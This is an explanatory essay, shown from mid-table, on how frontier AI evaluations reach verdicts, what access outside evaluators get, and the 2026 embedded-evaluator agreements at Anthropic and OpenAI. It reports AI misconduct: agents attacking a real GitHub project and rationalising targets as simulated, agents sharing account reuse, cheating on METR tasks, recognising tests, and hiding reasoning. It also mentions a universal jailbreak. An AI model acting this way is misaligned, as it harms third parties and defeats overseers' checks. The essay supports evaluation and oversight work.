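| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven models | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 4.5% to 14.4% | Fail | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 11.4% to 35.2% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 14.5% | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 (0%) | 0% to 8.0% | Undecided | Undecided | Pass |

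In the undecided cases, the verdict depends on whether the evaluator or the developer has the burden of proof. Given the pooled result and a pass mark of 5 percent, the system passes if the evaluator must show that the rate is above the mark, because the evidence falls just short, but it fails if the developer must show that the rate is below the mark. The same is true with a pass mark of 10 percent, even though the observed rate is below it. A rule that ignored uncertainty and used only the observed rate would fail the system at 5 percent and pass it at 10.

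The pooled rate is also misleading because it does not describe any of the models. Mythos 5 fails at all three pass marks when counted alone, but the other models' lower rates bring the pooled rate under the 5 and 10 percent marks. The pooled rate also depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 only 10 times, it would have expected about two bad runs at the same rate, and the pooled rate would have been between 3 and 4 percent with no change in any model.

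Pooling can also make good behaviour look better established than it is. If the 44 runs were divided evenly among the other five models, each model had about nine. Nine runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 28 percent on the failure rate, so none of the five could pass on its own even if the limit were 10 percent.

Splitting the runs by model still leaves different settings mixed together. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed. A rate of rule-breaking calculated from these runs partly measures how often AISI misconfigured the prompt.

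The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Ten bad runs may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten separate decisions to misbehave. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent runs, the pooled interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 percent.

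It also matters whether actions or runs are counted. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, mostly from one sustained line of activity. Because a single run can contain many actions, dividing 19 by 122 (15.6 percent) does not give a failure rate.

The point where a test starts can change the result even more. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of AISI's original runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, the model began the GitHub attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI later ran 100 simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target 60 percent of the time. All three figures can be correct, because an agent that has run out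 of legitimate options is more likely to attack than one that has just started.

### When the scoring rule decides

A test can also produce several verdicts from the same transcripts if testers disagree about what counts as success. This happened with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

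GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

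Suppose a safety framework set a threshold at 24 hours. The model's estimate would be below it if METR counted cheating as failure, and above it if METR discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes. Even the lowest estimate would not establish that the model is below the threshold, because its interval also includes 24 hours.

Counting cheating as success credits a model with abilities it may not have, which makes a false fail (a safe system judged unsafe) more likely. A false pass becomes more likely if cheating counts as failure, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but removes evidence where it was already scarce. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and that METR was left without data on several informative long tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

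Cheating also has to be found before anyone can decide how to count it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the time horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from shortcuts and the figure was corrected. In a test of behaviour, the cheating in the same transcripts would itself be the bad result.

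METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not capable of fully automating AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and relied little on the model's time horizon.

Changing a question can have a similar effect. In AISI's replays of the GitHub incident, six of the seven models frequently attacked even though they said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and behaviour in three models.

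### Errors that favour a pass or a fail

Many faults in a test push the verdict in a predictable direction, which depends on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | Fault | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Weak elicitation, or poor tools and software around the model | False pass |
| Ability | Refusals and filters left on | False pass |
| Ability | Tasks that nobody could solve, or correct answers marked wrong | False pass |
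| Ability | Answers that the model has seen before or can look up | False fail |
| Behaviour | The model suspects that someone is judging its conduct | False pass |
| Behaviour | The model believes that its targets are not real | False fail |
| Behaviour | A prompt suggests that breaking the rules is the only way to succeed | False fail |
| Safeguards | Attackers weaker than the real ones | False pass |
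| Safeguards | Attackers with far more time and money than the real ones | False fail |

Weak elicitation is the most familiar of these faults. A modern agent depends heavily on its "harness", the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and controls when it retries. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness summarized earlier work, so testing it without this feature would have understated its ability.

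Spending on a test can affect the result as much as the software used. In one of AISI's hacking evaluations, the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could have reported a low score in good faith, but would have been wrong to present it as the most the model could achieve.

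An attack that rarely succeeds can still be a practical danger if attempts are cheap. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $50. The expected cost of one success is $50 ÷ 0.02, or $2,500, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

If a quick test misses a danger, evaluators may never run the more intensive tests that are most likely to find it. In its early approach, the AI Security Institute began with quick automated tests and ran more intensive ones when the results were concerning or surprising. It acknowledged that it did not know how reliably the quick tests could substitute for the intensive ones.

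Faulty tasks can matter just as much. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are impossible because files are missing, and a model solves 56 of the other 80. It has solved 70 percent of the valid tasks, but its reported score is 56 percent. With a danger threshold of 60 percent, the missing files alone would produce a false pass. But if an evaluator removes broken tasks after seeing the results, the choice of which tasks to remove can decide the verdict.

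When testers evaluate safeguards, they leave them on, and their attack has to be as good as a real attacker's. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically over long interactions. Testers who tried only simple prompts might have given the same safeguards a passing result.

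### Models that recognise a test

Better tasks do not solve the problem if a model behaves differently because it has detected the test. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. Doing badly could have helped the model avoid both outcomes, but it still got nearly everything right, which suggests that it was not hiding its abilities.

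But in 52 percent of the samples, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0 percent in comparison samples without the incentive. The good result may therefore show how the model behaves when it suspects someone is checking for this behaviour.

AISI's 100 simulated scenarios raise the same difficulty. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 60 percent for Mythos 5, 0.3 percent for its successor Mythos 5.1, 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 1 percent for Opus 5 and zero for Opus 5.5.

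The zero results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 seem to have different causes. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. That is more reassuring, but newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

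A model can also recognise that its surroundings are artificial without suspecting that it is being evaluated. Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate could therefore overstate how often it would attack in real use, where it would have less reason to think that nobody could be hurt.

The GitHub incident makes it hard to excuse bad behaviour on this ground, since Mythos 5 also claimed that real targets were simulated. AISI's researchers listed 15 types of plainly invalid argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. In one, Mythos 5 took a file called CLAUDE.md to mean that an AI ran the project, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. If these errors had been random, some should have led models to conclude that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found none that did.

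They describe this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This recommendation seems right for deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, but it is less helpful for estimating a rate, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened in a setting the model believed was real. The researchers also had to rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

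When models can recognise tests, a record with less misbehaviour can be more worrying. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. METR wrote that it might become more concerned that models had learned to evade detection if a later model showed much less of this behaviour. An evaluator would then need other evidence, such as how the developer had trained and monitored the model, to tell whether it had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

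### Could an outsider reach a verdict?

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, partly to inform future standards for evaluation reports. It wants reports to disclose the following, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim under test, such as the limit of a model's ability, a comparison between systems or the strength of its safeguards;
- enough about the tasks to show what the test measures;
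- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, including time, tokens, attempts and cost;
- the methods of elicitation, and how closely the test resembles the situation that the claim concerns;
- the checks for cheating, test recognition, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a shorter version of the same list. A report that followed it would prevent many of the misunderstandings described above, because readers could see that a hacking score was measured at a budget where performance was still rising, or that a time horizon depended on how the evaluator counted cheating.

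But the list does not include a pass mark or an uncertainty interval. If a report gave a hacking success rate of 12 percent and everything on the list, a reader could judge whether the test was well designed, but not whether 12 percent was too high unless someone had set a limit, preferably before the test. The reader would also need the number of independent runs to tell how precise the figure was. Three successes in 25 runs and 300 in 2,500 both give 12 percent, but the Wilson intervals are about 4 to 30 percent and 11 to 13 percent.

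METR disclosed enough about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for an outsider to conclude that the time horizon is unreliable. It explained the claim, which versions of the model it had used, how it treated cheating, and the resulting intervals. Even with this disclosure, an outsider who wanted to assess METR's judgement on the Critical threshold would also need the evidence OpenAI had shared with METR and a way to translate the threshold into test results.

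The playbook is weakest for cases like the GitHub attack, because it explicitly leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment or a tendency to behave badly. Its list would still help readers understand the setup, but it would not settle how often an agent may attack a stranger's project, or whether an agent should fail if it believes the stranger is simulated.

An outsider could sometimes conclude from a report that met OpenAI's standard that a model had failed. If the threshold described a specific act, one documented, valid run in which the model carried it out would be enough. To confirm a pass, the outsider would need to know how rare failures must be, how many independent runs the evaluator did, and how likely the evaluator's checks were to catch a failure.

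## What outside evaluators can see and what they can conclude from it

Few outside evaluators get all the information they would need to confirm that a system has passed. What they get depends largely on what the developer asks them to do. Some check the developer's reasoning without ever using the model, while others run new tests but never see how the developer reached its own conclusion.

### Checking the developer's work and running new tests

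The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for outside assessments. The forum's members are frontier AI companies, so the list reflects developers' views.

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The evaluator may rerun tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the whole argument from the results to the release decision.
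- Robustness means examining the developer's safety claims by other methods. The evaluator designs its own tests or attacks the safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise that it lacks, such as a biologist's help in designing a test.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has a similar list. Its "independent evaluations" are robustness work, and its "methodology reviews" are a kind of confirmation. OpenAI also asks subject-matter experts to try a model on their own scenarios and fill in surveys, which is closest to supplementation. For GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios with a version of the model that answers any request, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

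These jobs reveal different failures. A methodology review can show that a test was too easy or measured the wrong thing, but as the Frontier Model Forum notes, it can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Rerunning the test may catch those errors but will repeat any flaw in its design. A review of the whole argument relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work rather than how they work in practice. New tests are the best way to find a danger that the developer never looked for. Even if they find nothing, the developer's own tests may still have been poor.

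### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out that testing only the released version of such a model misses a key risk, because attackers can fine-tune the model (train it further) to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm.

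OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to comply with unsafe requests and then giving it extra training in biology or hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the resulting models did not reach the High threshold in either area.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and a third reviewer, Daniel Kang, to check its method but not to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers who wrote it, and unpublished details of the training data. The first transcripts they saw came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had given the same kind of training.

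METR (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted recommendations for better tests or better elicitation that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. It made these changes, among others:

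- It added training data on faulty laboratory protocols, so that the attacker's version would be better at troubleshooting.
- It added a new troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen before.
- It reported refusals separately from other failures.
- It tried stronger agent software in the hacking tests.
- It stated how much computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have.

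OpenAI rejected three highly urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one, which OpenAI expected to bring little further gain. The others were to run a comparison involving the refusals of its closed models and to drop a test called ProtocolQA from its criteria.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR inferred that this test was especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran the models.

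METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It counts eight as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High threshold, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

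The review seems to have improved the tests considerably. But the reviewers could not have established that gpt-oss failed, because they did not know what score would count as failing. At most, they could have found that OpenAI had not shown that the model passed.

### Levels of access

Until recently, there was no common way to describe how much access an evaluator had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its output. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its activations, the internal values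 it computes as it processes text.

The information covers the training data, the setup the model will run in, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels (AL).

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards, training checkpoints and visible reasoning | Topics excluded from the training data; system prompt; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
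| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word | How the developer ran its own tests; tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, including direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

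The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not specify what this means in practice, but it mentions three standards that could be appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match each standard to a level, though they accept that others may read the code differently. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, does not necessarily satisfy the code.

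AL1 is the lowest level but still requires substantial access. A researcher with an ordinary chatbot account falls well short of it, and so does an evaluator who gets the right version of the model for only a week. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit minor updates, while AL2 might suit models with significantly greater abilities. They also think companies could clearly provide AL2 already.

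They suggest AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. A finding of failure matters most in those cases, yet as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. An evaluator who is given the developer's full test records but only a week may not have time to read them. Hidden triggers that make a model misbehave are very hard to find from its answers alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

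### Which failures each kind of access can reveal

A record of a model doing something dangerous is evidence of failure, however the evaluator obtained it. Deeper access to the model mainly helps evaluators interpret good results and find failures that don't show up in its answers.

| What the evaluator has | Failures it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface only | The released product gives dangerous help, or its safeguards break | That the model lacks a dangerous ability |
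| Model without safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability | That ordinary users could get at this ability |
| Visible reasoning | The model knowingly cheated, broke a rule or underperformed | That a model with innocent reasoning has innocent aims |
| Training checkpoints and data | The model trained on the test's answers, or a behaviour disappeared during training | Whether the model lost the behaviour or learned to hide it |
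| Internal records and staff | The developer broke its own rules, its monitoring missed something, or the model misbehaved inside the company | That nothing worse happened outside the records provided |

A researcher who has only the public interface can't tell a weak model from a well-guarded one. Suppose a model solves 3 of 100 attack tasks through its public interface and 60 of 100 without its safeguards. The first score alone would suggest that the model has little ability, and the second alone would suggest that the product is dangerous. Together, they show that the model is dangerous but its safeguards stop most of the attacks. OpenAI says the organisations that tested GPT-5 on hacking and biology used versions with and without safeguards for this purpose.

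Fine-tuning can bring out still more, which makes it especially useful to evaluators of models that users can modify themselves.

Access to word probabilities helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a harmful choice depends on a single word that the model picks 0.2 percent of the time, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.2 percent figure directly after one attempt. This access is less useful for long tasks in which the danger depends on many steps.

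Visible reasoning can reveal why a model did badly. If a model writes that it will answer incorrectly to avoid attention, an evaluator can see that the failure was deliberate, whereas the wrong answer alone would look like inability. But OpenAI found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning could learn to hide them while still misbehaving. An evaluator therefore also needs to know whether the developer penalised the model in this way, and usually has to take the developer's word for it.

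Evaluators can also look for hidden behaviour by testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If an early version solved hacking tasks that the final version fails, the final version may be performing below its ability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing whether training has suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour.

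Knowing what a model was trained on can also show that a score is misleading. OpenAI had trained its hacking version of gpt-oss on college-level hacking challenges, so it left that version's results on those challenges out of the model card. An outsider who ran the same challenges without knowing this might have mistaken memorized answers for skill. Outsiders rarely get such details. Charnock and colleagues found that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

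Evaluators can find some failures only if they have access to a company's internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator testing Claude through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, could not have tested those systems.

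METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also relied on internal information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Part of this conclusion concerns the companies' monitoring, which cannot be measured by testing a model alone.

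Records from inside the company have gaps too. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the range of dates METR could examine. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts, which did not capture all the relevant activity. METR could establish what the agents in those transcripts did, but could not rule out worse behavior by other agents.

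When evaluators can't see something for themselves, they may ask for a company attestation, in which the developer formally confirms it. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on specific assurances from OpenAI for many of its checks, including an assurance that METR had not missed any way of drawing out the model's abilities. METR's conclusion therefore depends on those assurances being true, since METR can vouch only for its own tests.

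### Time, secret tests and changing models

The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Apollo Research and the UK institute had even less for Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones or repeat any that went wrong.

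Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can conclude from clean results. If one run of a long task takes a day and the developer allows 20 runs at once, an evaluator can finish 140 runs in a week. If all of them are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.1 percent on the rate of misbehaviour. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 15 days, even if nothing went wrong.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much more evaluators can learn with extra time. OpenAI and METR had planned two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. On the second visit, they clarified how OpenAI had put the data together. On the third, they received a more complete set of transcripts, and METR learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

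Evaluators have reason to keep their tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. That would inflate the score on an ability test, but on a test of behaviour or safeguards it would make a false pass more likely, because the developer might fix only the tested cases.

OpenAI offers "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning it does not keep what evaluators send to the model. This protects the tests but makes it harder for OpenAI to notice if someone misuses a model that lacks safeguards. It may be reasonable to balance these aims differently for a set of biology questions than for a test of whether the model lies.

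The model may also change between the test and the release. OpenAI often gives evaluators early checkpoints so they can start sooner, but a good result on an early version may not hold for the final one. After a bad result, the developer can say it has since fixed the problem, and the evaluator can't dispute this without testing again.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. That avoids most of the mismatch between what is tested and what is released, but waiting for the final version leaves less time for testing before release. Evaluators could do most of their work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. They could also keep access to the tested version after release so that someone else can check their results.

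### Why developers restrict access

Developers object to wider access mainly because of security, trade secrets and cost. An evaluator with a model that never refuses could use it to plan a real attack, and one who has studied the filters knows how to get past them. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry what they learn from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary".

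Wider access also takes up the developer's staff time, can delay a release, and can require a lot of computing power. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits during the Hugging Face investigation.

Charnock and colleagues argue that practices from other industries could reduce most of these risks. Developers could let evaluators analyse a model's internals through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators could read sensitive documents in a supervised room on site, and use accounts that expire automatically and record every action. A dedicated contact at the company and common access standards would shorten negotiations.

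Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which neither side can see the other's private data. It could also keep the evaluator's tests secret, which ordinary work on the developer's machines does not. But current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large computations.

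Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its costs, since companies often pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deep access. A company may volunteer for a shallow test precisely because it costs little and reveals little. The Hugging Face investigation is better evidence that on-site work is feasible. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and protected its secrets by redacting METR's published report, so the investigators saw much more than usual, although the public could not check all of it.

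### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a released model without the developer's approval and choose their own questions. However, they may break the developer's terms of use, especially if they attack the safeguards. The developer could then close their accounts or sue them.

In October 2024, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluations of AI. Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that many speakers wanted "safe harbors" for evaluators. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. General-purpose AI lacked the legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws that software security already had.

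A safe harbour would let more people look for failures, but it would not give them deeper access to closed models. A developer would also have to distinguish good-faith testers from criminals who claim to be doing research, which is harder when it hasn't vetted them in advance.

Uninvited testers also need someone to report to. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that security testers have standard rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that his own process for AI was to write a paper and post it online. A flaw in a model may affect every company that builds on that model, so it is unclear whether the researcher should tell only the model's developer or those companies too.

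## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based inside the developer and use its internal systems. Unlike researchers who test a released model uninvited, they can look for failures that would never show up in a public product, but they have to negotiate with the developer over what they see and what they may publish.

### The September pledges

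On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that he wanted these evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

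Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should also have "editorial independence".

Both phrases are open to interpretation. A senior safety researcher and a new recruit in sales are both employees, but they have access to very different information. A company that gives up editorial control may still expect to delete trade secrets from a report, and it may define trade secrets broadly.

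Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control oversight.

### The October dispute over publication

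As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at more than one company at a time.

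The companies' worry about protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be a safety problem. If a developer changes its model's design so that the model does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down, monitors that read the written reasoning will miss more. An evaluator needs to know about that change, even though rivals would also like to know how the new design works.

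Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

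Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's right to redact could amount to strict control if it treated most of what evaluators learned as confidential. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more open in its negotiations with some evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, also from Reuters. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

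### The agreements at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
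- Those in the highest tier get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio in the lowest. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team is kept separate from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

| Term | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (Faculty) |
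| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and duration | Six people | Unclear | Unclear; both companies plan to invest over five years |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Material for reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | More limited access than METR's | More limited access than METR's |
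| Approval of staff and interviews | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Unclear | Unclear |
| Control of the report | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic must approve publication | Weaker rights than METR's |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Anthropic can refuse approval | Unclear |
| Disputes | METR can object in public without revealing the redacted text | Unclear | Unclear |

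### The agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four will work on alignment and safeguards, but on different terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

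| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks from early December | Unclear | Interpretability researchers; duration unclear |
| What they may see | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Models' internal workings |
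| Exclusions | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share | Other training runs, in the first phase | Unclear |
| Approval of staff and interviews | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and the researchers it may consult | Unclear | Unclear |
| Control of the report | Apollo, which plans two reports | Transluce, but without results on internal-only models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope | Goodfire will publish some findings |
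| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice |
| Disputes | OpenAI's dispute procedure; Apollo can explain its limits in public | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

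### When the public can learn of a failure

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, so if the two disagree about a failure, METR's main power is to tell people, which makes its publication rights important.

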